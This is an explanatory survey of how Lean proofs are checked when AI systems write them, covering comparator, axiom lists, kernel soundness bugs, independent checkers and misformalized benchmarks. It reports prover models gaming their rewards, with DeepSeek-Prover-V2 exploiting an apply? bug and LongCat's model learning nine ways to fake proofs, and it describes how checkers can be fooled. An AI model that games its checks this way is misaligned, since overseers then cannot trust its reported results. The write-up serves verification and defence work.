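The Lean Language Reference now has a chapter, *Validating a Lean Proof*, on how to check that a proof is real. It distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This classification seems right even for a model with no intention to deceive, since training can favor anything that passes the check.

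The chapter describes four checks, each stricter than the one before:

| Check | What it catches | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor, or a build with no errors or warnings | Unfinished goals, `sorry` in this theorem, honest bugs in tactics | The imported libraries are honest and declare no unsound axioms |
| List of axioms | `sorry` in anything the theorem depends on, and added axioms | The authors of the imported libraries are honest |
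| Replay with lean4checker | Theorems that entered the environment without a proper kernel check | The saved files are well formed, and no code has compromised the computer or changed the meaning of the statement |
| Comparator | Deliberately misleading proofs, including ones that change the statement | The trusted statement is right, the sandbox is secure, and the checkers do not all share a bug |

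The check marks are enough for everyday work, but they don't show whether a theorem depends on an unfinished proof elsewhere. If the theorem about even numbers cited a lemma whose proof was `sorry`, the check marks would still appear beside the theorem. The command `#print axioms sum_of_evens` would include `sorryAx` in its list, because Lean checks all of the theorem's dependencies, direct and indirect. For ordinary mathematics, the list should contain no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

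The third check is for errors in the environment itself. Lean processes proofs in parallel, and a bug in how it combines the results could add a theorem to the environment without checking it. Someone could also write a tactic that does this deliberately. lean4checker reads the saved files and rechecks every proof in them with the kernel.

The lean4checker tool has its own weaknesses. It passed the kind of fake proof that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had produced, probably because the theorem was not in the saved file and there was nothing to replay. It also loads saved files without checking their format, so an attacker could construct a file that interferes with the tool. Someone also has to build the project first, which runs any code the author put in it. If that code takes over the computer, "no further meaningful checks are possible", according to the manual.

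### How comparator works

A few days after Zhu's diagnosis, Rute (2025) proposed that Lean have an officially supported judge for proofs. Two tools already existed, Lewis's autograder and SafeVerify, but neither had official support. In the earlier discussion, Rute had argued that such tools must also be easy to use, because otherwise "people will be lazy and not use them".

The Lean FRO has since built comparator, originally to judge language models' proofs in the AIMO competitions on the website Kaggle. According to Reservoir's *Comparator* page, it starts from two files. Someone trustworthy writes the challenge, which contains the theorem with `sorry` as its proof. The model supplies the solution, which should contain the same theorem with a real proof. Comparator then goes through these steps:

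1. It builds both files in a sandbox, which restricts what the code in them can do to the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the statements and proof terms from each build into a plain data format.
3. It checks that the theorem has the same statement in both exports, along with every definition that the statement uses.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, normally the standard three.
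5. It sends the whole exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, through the independent checker nanoda.

The third step is the main advance over the other checks. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that a kernel does not protect readers from a file that is logically correct but designed to fool them. For example, an author could change a definition so deep in the file's dependencies that no referee would look there, or use characters that look alike. Comparator compares the fully explicit statements that the kernel reads, so the file's appearance does not affect the result.

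Anyone who checks a proof inside Lean also trusts the parser, the elaborator and the rest of the system to pass the right thing to the kernel. Exporting the proof removes the need for that trust, at least for the proof itself. Lean still elaborates the statement in the challenge file, but the model did not write that text.

The user must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because the solution's code might have altered the challenge. The user also has to trust the sandbox, comparator's own code and the kernel. With nanoda switched on, only one of the two kernels has to be correct.

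Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the `apply?` bug, which affected DeepSeek's three proofs, among the problems that comparator does not address. This is hard to reconcile with Zhu's diagnosis that the theorem was missing from the environment. In that case, the exported solution would have contained nothing to match against the challenge, and comparator should have rejected the proofs.

Comparator is not enough on its own for problems that require an answer as well as a proof. If the challenge is to decide whether a conjecture is true or false and prove it, the challenge file contains a blank for the answer and a theorem stating that the conjecture is equivalent to the answer. According to the documentation, a solution could fill the blank with the conjecture itself. The equivalence would then be trivial to prove, and comparator would accept it, so a person or another program has to check the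 answer.

### Proofs by compiled evaluation

A calculation can settle some statements, such as the claim that a particular large number is prime. Lean's `decide` tactic proves such a statement by evaluating a procedure that returns true or false. The kernel can do this evaluation using its own rules, but this is slow for large calculations. `native_decide` instead compiles the procedure into machine code, runs it and accepts the result without having the kernel check it.

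This is much faster, but the proof now depends on the compiler and on every piece of replacement code in the libraries. Authors can attach a faster implementation to a function, which the compiled program uses instead of the definition that the kernel sees. Nothing guarantees that the two agree. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, describes this as trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". In his view, listing the axiom for compiled evaluation is useful only for checking that a proof doesn't use it. The manual's guidance is more relaxed for tactics such as `bv_decide`, which use compiled evaluation internally in a fixed way vetted by Lean's developers.

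Up to Lean version 4.28, the kernel called the compiled code while it was checking the proof. The list of axioms then contained general entries such as `Lean.trustCompiler`, from which a reader couldn't tell what had been calculated. According to release notes in the Lean Language Reference, a bug also sometimes left `Lean.trustCompiler` off the list.

Breitner (2026) explains in *Heads up* that, since Lean 4.29, the tactic runs the calculation itself and, if the result is true, adds an axiom that states exactly that result. The kernel no longer calls the compiler. The list of axioms has one entry for each calculation, and users can click on an entry to find the tactic that added it. The result is no more reliable than before, but readers can see which results they have to trust. External checkers, which have no access to Lean's compiler, should also be able to check the rest of the proof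 by assuming the result.

Later in 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, showed what can happen when the compiled code and the definition disagree. It includes a screenshot of a very short "proof" of the theorem in Lean 4.33.1 with blue check marks beside it. The company had found a function for cutting up strings that, on certain extreme inputs, returned one result by its definition and another when compiled. The kernel could prove the first result, and compiled evaluation added the second as an axiom. The two results contradict each other, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

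The kernel had worked correctly, since the theorem did follow from the axioms in use. The list of axioms had a fourth entry with `native_decide` in its name, so anyone who printed the list would have seen the problem. Comparator would have rejected the proof if it permitted only the three standard axioms. The mismatch affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed part of it within about three hours of the report and the rest within five days.

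Trail of Bits came across this mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new way of reviewing code. Nobody had trained a model to find it, but a model under training could find a similar one. If the evaluation program checked only whether the file compiled, that model would earn a reward for every problem in its training set.

### When search and training find the loopholes

de Moura (2026), in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, told mathematicians at Stanford that "reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut". Two studies from 2026 give an idea of how much this can distort results.

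Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, studied search, which tries many approaches without changing the model. Their program builds a tree of proof plans in ordinary language, and a model writes several complete Lean proofs for each plan. The program selects which plans to explore further using the share of these proofs that compile and a score from a model acting as critic. They compared this with having the model write the same number of independent proofs.

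Their evaluation program counted a proof as successful if it compiled and did not contain the word `sorry`. They then used Lean to list the axioms behind every successful proof from three models on four benchmarks. They found a problem only with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on the 659 problems of PutnamBench.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
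|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Every proof that the audit removed depended on `sorryAx`. Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15, in which the original bug no longer kept the theorem out of the environment. With the `apply?` trick, `sorryAx` therefore appeared in the list of axioms, but the word `sorry` still didn't appear in the text. The model was still producing the kind of proofs that had worked on the older version, and a different gap in the checking let them through.

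The search produced more fake proofs, but it isn't clear that it favored them. At 128 attempts, the audit removed 43% of the solutions from search and 44% of those from independent proofs. At 32 attempts, the shares were 41% and 31%, but the counts are small and come from a single run. Vamshi and Yang do not blame the search either. Still, the unaudited score for this model was almost twice the real one.

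The audit looks for `sorryAx`, so it would miss a valid proof of the wrong statement. The second study found several kinds of fake proofs of this type.

In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the LongCat team at the Chinese company Meituan describes training a model with 560 billion parameters to write Lean proofs. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that passed suddenly shot up. The evaluation program checked that the file compiled and that the text of the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could write whatever it liked in the rest of the file. The team went through the suspicious proofs and found nine patterns of cheating. Checks that already existed would have caught them:

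| Check | Fake proofs it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Compare the full statement, with all its definitions, against a trusted copy | Replacing the theorem with a trivial one of the same name; adding a contradictory assumption for the whole file; redefining a concept that the problem uses; giving a standard symbol, such as the one for divisibility, a false meaning; altering a definition supplied with the problem |
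| Confirm that the theorem is in the environment | Telling Lean to stop reading before it reaches the theorem |
| List the axioms | Adding an unproved assumption as an axiom |
| Export the proof and check it again | Marking the proof as `unsafe` to allow circular reasoning; adding new commands or syntax to get around normal elaboration |

Five of the nine changed the theorem's meaning. Comparing the theorem's text could not detect most of these, because they changed the definitions of its terms without changing its wording.

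The team wrote a program that searches the structure of a Lean file for these patterns, added it to the reward, and restarted training from step 80. They tested both versions of the model on 1,024 training problems. The version trained with the old reward, taken at step 100, solved 999 problems according to the old checks but only 286 according to the new check. The version trained with the repaired reward, taken at step 96, solved fewer according to the old checks (702) but more according to the new check (499).

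The repair was incomplete, as 203 of the 702 proofs that passed the old checks still failed the new one. The restart may be partly responsible, since the model had begun to cheat at about step 80.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* relies on examining the text of the file, so someone has to anticipate each way of cheating, and a tenth pattern might get through. Comparator works without a list of tricks because it checks whether the file produced the right theorem, which axioms the theorem uses and whether the kernel accepts the proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend making the check in the reward itself as strict as possible, and the LongCat results support them. An audit after training can correct the score, but by then the model has spent part of its training learning to write fake proofs.

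## Kernel bugs and independent checkers

Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, which reveals a fake proof that uses `sorry` or an extra axiom. This check misses a proof that exploits a kernel bug, because such a proof needs no extra assumption. The kernel has accepted a step that violates its rules, and one such step can be enough to prove `False`. Because `False` has no constructors, its recursor has no cases to cover, so it can turn a proof of `False` into a proof of any statement, including both Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation.

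In the Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard describes two reactions to AI-generated Lean proofs and agrees with neither. Some people consider the proofs definitely correct. Others say the checking doesn't mean much, because Lean has had a soundness bug and could well have more, and because models will game their rewards. How far a checked proof can be trusted depends largely on how often kernels fail and whether other checkers fail on the same proofs.

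### Soundness bugs before July 2026

According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel throughout its release history. For Lean 4, the developers rewrote almost everything except the kernel, which they extended to make it faster. They added built-in arithmetic for large numbers, nested inductive types and a direct way to read one field of a record. The extended kernel has had some soundness bugs, including one in the arithmetic in 2022. Carneiro found another while proving parts of his own checker correct. He thinks ordinary testing catches few such bugs, because they tend to be in places where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong.

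Rocq has had more trouble, and its developers keep a public list of critical bugs. In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude to search for proofs of `False` in several checkers. He found seven in Rocq, several in Lean's unofficial checkers and none in Lean's official kernel.

The clean result for Lean did not last. By August 21, its developers had fixed at least eight faults in the official kernel or the code around it that could lead to a false proof. AI helped find most of them.

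Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on July 22. The kernel must reject any declaration that contains free variables, because they act like unproved assumptions. It did so for theorems and ordinary definitions but not for opaque definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that an attack had to run in the same process as the kernel, where a malicious program already had more direct ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator.

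### The false refutation of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Nobody has found an exception in almost a century.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and it passed both Lean's official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the developers pushed a fix within an hour.

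The bug in the official kernel was in how it handled nested inductive types. A type is nested if one of its constructors stores members of the type inside some other type. For example, a family tree can be defined as a person with a list of smaller family trees, one for each child. To handle the list of trees, the kernel makes a special copy of the list type for trees and checks the copy.

Some container types also carry a label that none of their constructors uses. The kernel dropped such labels when it made its copy, so it never checked them. An attacker could put an ill-typed expression in the label and derive `False`. Lean's elaborator would have caught the expression, but a program in the file can bypass the elaborator and send a declaration straight to the kernel.

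Nanoda did check the label, but it had its own bug, which affected expressions that read one field of a record, such as the first half of a pair. Such an expression names the record's type, and the old version of nanoda did not check that the name was right. The false proof put one of these expressions in the place that the official kernel did not check.

Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and the fix came out about a week before anyone reported Lean's bug, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find the kernel bug had only just become available.

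The third checker, Carneiro's Lean4Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code.

The kernel has to reject bad declarations however they reach it. Some people proposed limiting what programs in a Lean file can do, but de Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker can also write Lean's saved files directly or alter the computer's memory.

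### What OpenAI's models found

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean FRO look for more bugs, using an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The release notes Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) list the results, along with faults from other sources. The main bugs of the summer were these:

| Release with the fix | Fault | Did nanoda reject the false proof? |
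|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Free variables in opaque definitions | Not reported |
| July 28 | Unchecked labels in nested types | The current version did, an older one did not |
| August 10 | Failure to recognize that some universes can turn out to be `Prop` | Yes |
| August 21 | Equality checks that depended on earlier checks | Yes |
| August 21 | Treating some propositions as data | No |
| August 21 | Memory corruption in Lean's runtime | Yes, because it doesn't use that runtime |

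The bug in equality checking came from an attempt to save time by grouping expressions that Lean's kernel had already found equal. Without this grouping, the kernel sometimes accepts A ≡ B and B ≡ C but rejects A ≡ C, which is harmless in itself. With it, the kernel would accept A ≡ C once it had accepted the other two. This was also correct, since A ≡ C follows from Lean's rules, but it meant that the kernel could return different results for the same check at different times. A carefully ordered file used this inconsistency to build a recursor whose type did not match its computation rule, and then to prove `False`. An OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits.

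The bug that nanoda shared is more worrying. Because Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, the kernel must not let anyone read data out of a proof. To enforce this ban, the kernel has to check whether an expression is a proof. It did so by simplifying a type as far as possible and inspecting the result. If the simplification got stuck, the kernel treated the expression as something other than a proof, when it should have rejected it. An attacker could deliberately make the simplification get stuck and so get around the ban. The Lean FRO believes that Lean4Lean did not have the bug.

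These bugs don't seem to have affected ordinary mathematics. The July bugs all required someone to send a malformed declaration directly to the kernel, and the repaired kernel still accepts all of Mathlib.

### How much a second checker adds

Suppose one checker accepts a false proof with probability p and another with probability q. If their failures are independent, both accept it with probability pq. If p and q are both one in a thousand, pq is one in a million.

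If the checkers' errors are not independent, the probability that both accept a false proof is p times the chance that the second accepts a false proof the first has already accepted. If the second checker also makes half of the first one's mistakes, this probability is one in 2,000, half the risk of using the first checker alone.

Two checkers can wrongly accept the same false proof more often than the product of their error rates would predict, even if they share no code. Suppose that 1% of false proofs involve nested inductive types, that each checker wrongly accepts a tenth of those, and that neither accepts any other false proof. Each checker then accepts 0.01 × 0.1 of all false proofs, or one in a thousand. If their errors on proofs with nested inductive types are independent, both accept 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. This is a hundred times the one in a million that results from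 multiplying their overall error rates.

Searching through many proofs raises the chance of accepting a false one, because only one has to pass. If two independent checkers have a one-in-a-million chance (pq) of both accepting a random false proof, and a model in training submits a million such proofs, the chance that at least one passes both is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

An attacker who knows a bug in each checker can try to trigger both in one proof, as the Collatz disproof did. Because such a proof is not random, pq is irrelevant, and all that matters is whether any false proof exists that both checkers accept. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the July 28 bug allowed exploits to be combined this way, and urges anyone who handles malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

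de Moura nevertheless concludes that independent checking works, since the disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. Paulson is less impressed. On his blog, Machine Logic, he wrote in July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a prover's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught every kernel bug in Selsam's first batch. This doesn't fully answer Paulson, because people found those bugs by looking for them and not because two checkers disagreed. But had a model used one of them in a false proof, nanoda would have rejected it. That seems a good enough reason to run a second checker, though not to multiply the probabilities.

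### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean FRO (2026) argues that disagreement between two independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone. To encourage more independent kernels, it runs a public test suite called the *Lean Kernel Arena*, which in early December 2026 listed 36 checkers in languages that included Rust, Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and TeX. Each checker runs on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. The Arena ranks checkers first by wrong acceptances, then by wrong rejections, then by the time they take to check Mathlib.

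Twenty-seven of the checkers accept none of the invalid proofs, although some of these decline tests they can't handle, which doesn't count against them. The official kernel gives the right answer on all 247 tests that have an expected one, but the developers add tests for bugs they have already fixed. A perfect score shows only that a checker has none of the bugs the suite covers.

The other nine make 29 wrong acceptances in total, an average of 0.3 per test. Six checkers, written in five programming languages, accept the same invalid proof, which involves nested inductive types, whereas independent mistakes would be scattered across the 97 tests. Much as in the calculation above, the failures cluster in a difficult part of the logic.

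The 36 entries also aren't all independent. Two are versions of the official kernel, and others are translations of one another or the same code built for a different platform. Still, the variety makes it harder to write a false proof that every checker accepts. Rechecking also now takes little computation, with the fastest checker using about a thirtieth of the official kernel's computing time on Mathlib.

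### Checkers with a proof of soundness

Tests can show that a checker avoids particular mistakes. A verified checker comes with a formal proof that it accepts no false statement, which would rule out all programming mistakes of this kind.

MetaRocq did this first for Rocq. Carneiro describes it as a formalization of Rocq's theory in Rocq, together with a verified kernel. MetaRocq has to assume that computation in Rocq's logic always ends, because Rocq could not prove this without proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Lean4Lean cannot make the same assumption, because some computations in Lean never end.

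Lean4Lean is the corresponding project for Lean. Carneiro wrote a complete checker in Lean, stated Lean's typing rules as a formal definition, and began proving that the program follows them. In his paper, he had proved this for some representative functions, and the largest gap was inductive types. The bug behind the Collatz disproof involved inductive types, and de Moura thinks that trying to finish the proof would have exposed it. Lean4Lean follows the official kernel's code closely, so it inherits bugs, but verifying it would also reveal a lot about the official kernel. In October 2026, de Moura expected the work to be complete within months.

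In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that he did not want to wait that long. At the end of July he began his first attempt, a modified version of nanoda that justified each of its steps in set theory. If it found two expressions definitionally equal, it also had to prove that they stood for the same set. Anyone could then trust a particular result without trusting the program.

The bookkeeping made this too slow. One problem was the simple step of applying a function λx : A. t to an argument a. Type theorists can usually infer from the typing rules that a belongs to A. The checker had established only that the whole expression stands for a member of some set, which does not imply that a belongs to A, so it had to check this separately. Breitner abandoned the program after a few weeks, by which time it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib.

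Breitner's next checker, con-leche, has one general proof instead of a new proof for each step. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, based on Carneiro's interpretation of types as sets. That interpretation maps `False` to the empty set, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`.

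This assumes that the set theory behind the model, with its inaccessible cardinals, is consistent. It also relies on Lean's official kernel to have checked the consistency proof correctly. This is circular, since con-leche is supposed to guard against mistakes in that kernel, but many other checkers can repeat the check. The Arena includes the con-leche project as a test, and 27 of the 36 checkers accept it.

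The proof also covers the program as Breitner and Claude wrote it, not the machine code that runs. Lean's compiler and runtime could still introduce errors, and the runtime has had several. One of the August bugs came from a counter that counts the references to an object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, the counter could overflow, and an attacker could turn the resulting corruption into a proof of `False`.

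An experiment on the blog kirancodes.me shows that verified code can still depend on faulty software. A Claude agent ran a verified compression program written in Lean 105 million times on hostile inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found one in Lean's runtime that affected every version to date.

Breitner addresses this with con-ron, an AI translation of con-leche into Rust, with a proof that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. The two languages' compilers are unlikely to share the same bug, so a proof that passes both checkers is fairly safe from compiler errors. Since con-ron deliberately copies con-leche's algorithm, agreement between the two is reassuring only because that algorithm has a proof.

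Con-leche is fast enough for practical use. In the Arena, it checks Mathlib in about half the computing time of the official kernel, and mathematicians used it on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. However, it declines six of the Arena's valid tests, including a large project called Cedar, so a proof it declines may still be valid.

Lean now comes with the independent checkers nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron, and one command runs a project through all of them. De Moura writes that the current method does not scale to the largest AI-written projects, such as the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem or a newer development with over 50 million lines. A second check would be most useful for these projects because nobody is going to read their proofs in full.

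### The case for a smaller kernel

Paulson thinks the Collatz episode shows that Lean has too much in its kernel. HOL Light starts from a little logic and a simple theory of functions. Its users derive inductive types, recursive functions and arithmetic from these, outside the kernel. A mistake in a derivation can make a definition fail but cannot produce a contradiction. Lean instead builds inductive types into its rules, which gives it more rules that could be wrong.

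The derivations are tedious. Defining a recursive function, for instance, requires first proving that a function with the required properties exists. Isabelle has automated this work, so most users never see it. For people whose main concern is soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle (a verified version of HOL Light) over Isabelle, his own system. A Hacker News commenter puts HOL Light's kernel at about 500 lines, while van Doorn estimates 20,000 for Lean's.

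In the same discussion, defenders of the larger kernels cited their ability to compute. Lean's and Rocq's kernels can evaluate recursive functions, while HOL Light's does almost no evaluation and has to process a calculation as a series of separate inferences. People who use Lean and Rocq as programming languages also want definitions they can run. Others replied that Isabelle can export programs too, and that building recursion into the kernel is an outdated convenience now that formalization is fast.

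Paulson also blames stored proofs, which he compares to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that fails when you need it. De Moura has the better argument here, at least for proofs from a model. In an LCF-style prover, the proof author's tactics run in the same process as the kernel, and only the programming language's type system stops them from forging a theorem. Lean can export the proof term and check it in a separate process that runs none of the author's code.

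A prover can store proofs and still have a simpler kernel. While working on his abandoned checker, Breitner wrote a tool that constructs any Lean inductive type from five basic ones, including pairs and natural numbers, and proves that the usual rules hold for it. The tool automates essentially the work that Paulson recommends. A checker in the Arena called ind-models, which appears to use the tool, gets all 247 tests right and takes only 7% longer than the official kernel on Mathlib. That suggests Lean could remove much of the complicated code behind the July bugs with little loss of speed.

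### Whether models exploit kernel bugs unprompted

Models can find kernel bugs when asked. It is less clear whether a model would exploit one unprompted to get credit for a theorem it can't prove. Breitner has not seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without an explicit request. He has seen "only publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. The public information about the kernel bugs is consistent with this. OpenAI deliberately searched for them with its cybersecurity system, and it isn't clear what Kumar asked his model to do.

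Taken literally, though, Breitner's statement is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's fake proofs, which exploited a bug in `apply?` that nobody had asked the model to look for. LongCat's model also learned nine ways to get around its evaluation program. These cases involved the software around the kernel, where a model can more easily find an exploit by chance. A model that tries thousands of ordinary proofs will eventually use `apply?`. It is much less likely to accidentally write a program that builds a malformed type and passes it directly to the kernel.

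That gives some protection against random trial and error, but less against recent models, which can plan such an attack. Reinforcement learning would reward them if it worked. AI companies also publish little about their training runs, so outsiders might not hear about it if this happened.

Two formal-methods specialists have bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone will post an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator but contains a flaw that experienced Lean programmers need at least 48 hours to find. The one who expects this to happen argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and that the same will happen with Lean.

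His opponent, who writes programs that inspect and extend Lean, agrees that models will cheat and that more soundness bugs will turn up. He is betting that people will notice quickly. He argues that exploits need unusual code that stands out, and that they tend to break when someone looks at them in a different way. For example, the malformed type in the Collatz disproof causes an error when someone writes it as normal Lean source code. An exported proof is also plain data, which people can examine without running the attacker's programs. He worries, though, that a model could hide a small exploit in 100 million lines.

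The bet doesn't cleanly test whether models exploit the kernel, because it doesn't require the model to act unprompted. A proof of a subtly wrong statement would also count, and adding more kernels wouldn't catch it. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) gave comparator a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes). All six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement he had actually written was true.

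## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The checks described so far all take the formal statement as given. The kernel checks a proof against that statement and has no access to the English sentence the statement is meant to express. If the statement and the sentence differ in meaning, the statement is a misformalization. A model may then give a valid proof of the wrong theorem, or make thousands of attempts to prove a false statement.

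### How a statement goes wrong

On his blog Xena, Buzzard gives an example, here slightly rearranged, that compiles without complaint:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

A Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false if it lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement should require a, b and c to be positive. Lean only checks that a statement is well-formed, so the false version still compiles. No proof of it can compile, so a model that fails to prove it has done nothing wrong.

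Subtraction causes similar trouble. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, and natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 when working with them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem in the benchmark FormalMath that compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. The task is to prove that M is a proper subset of N, which is true because M is {2, 5, 10, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so b² − 4b becomes 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3, and N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}. This set doesn't contain 2, so the Lean statement is false and can't be proved. In other statements, replacing negative results with 0 makes the task easier. For example, a − b ≥ 0 holds for all natural numbers a and b.

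Mathlib also defines x/0 as 0. This doesn't lead to a contradiction, because the library's theorems about division require a nonzero denominator wherever they need one. But it changes the meaning of any statement whose author forgot that condition, and can make a false claim provable or a true one false. Normally no number x satisfies 1/x = 0, but in Lean x = 0 does. The claim that x/x = 1 for every real x, normally read as excluding x = 0, is false in Lean because 0/0 is 0.

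The same convention gives 0 as the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent whose formal statement was false because of this. The source statement was that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. In the agent's Lean version, the set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis but doesn't contain the identity.

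Contradictory hypotheses make a task trivial, since anything follows from a contradiction. One olympiad problem in the benchmark CombiBench concerns an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N. To express "minimal", the formalization assumed that the word does not repeat with any period smaller than N, including 0. But every word repeats with period 0, because shifting it by zero places leaves it unchanged. The audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues includes a model's proof that derives this contradiction in a few lines without addressing the actual problem.

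A formalization can also leave out part of the question. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0

for the sides a, b and c of a triangle, and then asks when the two sides of the inequality are equal. Several versions of the benchmark miniF2F contain only the inequality, so the task is easier than the one in the competition.

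A formal statement can differ from the original exercise without being worse. Ammanamanchi and colleagues object to the formal version of a linear algebra exercise in the benchmark ProofNet because it omits the condition that the vector space V is finite-dimensional, which they consider essential. The exercise asks for a proof that, given a linear map from V, some subspace of V shares only the zero vector with the map's kernel and is mapped onto its whole range. Any complement of the kernel has both properties, and the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, guarantees that a complement exists even when V is infinite-dimensional. The Lean statement is therefore true and slightly more general than the exercise.

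### How common misformalizations are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total. Many of these are copies of one another, because seven of the 13 are versions of miniF2F. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, and 398 of these are proven defects. The rest are warnings. One version of each benchmark gives an idea of the difference:

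| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Proven defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| miniF2F (a current Lean 4 version) | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| ProofNet (original) | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

A warning means that a checker found a risky expression and could not rule out the risk. For a subtraction a − b of natural numbers, for instance, the checker tries to prove b ≤ a from the hypotheses and reports the subtraction if it can't. The condition may still hold even if the checker can't prove it. The researchers checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 to be real problems.

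A defect counts as proven when the checker has found numbers that refute the statement, derived a contradiction from its hypotheses, or found an added axiom. Half of the proven defects are the 199 axioms in ProverBench, but an added axiom doesn't by itself make a problem's statement wrong. The other 199 defects affect at most 2% of the problems.

The real share is much higher, since most misformalizations can't be detected this way. *Ground False* (An, Min and colleagues, 2026) used Lean proofs, a model judge and human review to check 367 formalizations from ProofNet, and classified 104 (28%) as mathematically false and another 100 (27%) as not false but unfaithful to the source. In six other benchmarks, the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60%. Judgments of faithfulness depend on how strict the reviewers are, and the paper calls them "inherently subjective", but the count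 of false statements is less open to dispute.

False statements lower a model's score. If 28% of a benchmark's statements are false, a perfect prover can solve at most 72% of it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven defects and tested two models on both versions. Neither model solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected versions and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Twenty problems are too few to estimate the size of the effect on a whole benchmark, but the direction of the effect is clear.

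Formal statements that are too weak raise the score. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues switched from ProofNet to ProofNet#, a version in which people had repaired such statements, the provers' pass rates fell. Errors that raise the score can partly cancel errors that lower it, so a plausible total doesn't show that the individual problems are sound.

### When the statement is too long to read

An expert in Lean can immediately spot the mistake in Buzzard's two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Other statements depend on definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet, and a reader has to check those definitions too. One proposed formalization of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

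The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case. It lists all the groups from which every finite group is built, including the exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of it. According to Buzzard, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. He has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement is by far the best evidence that it is right.

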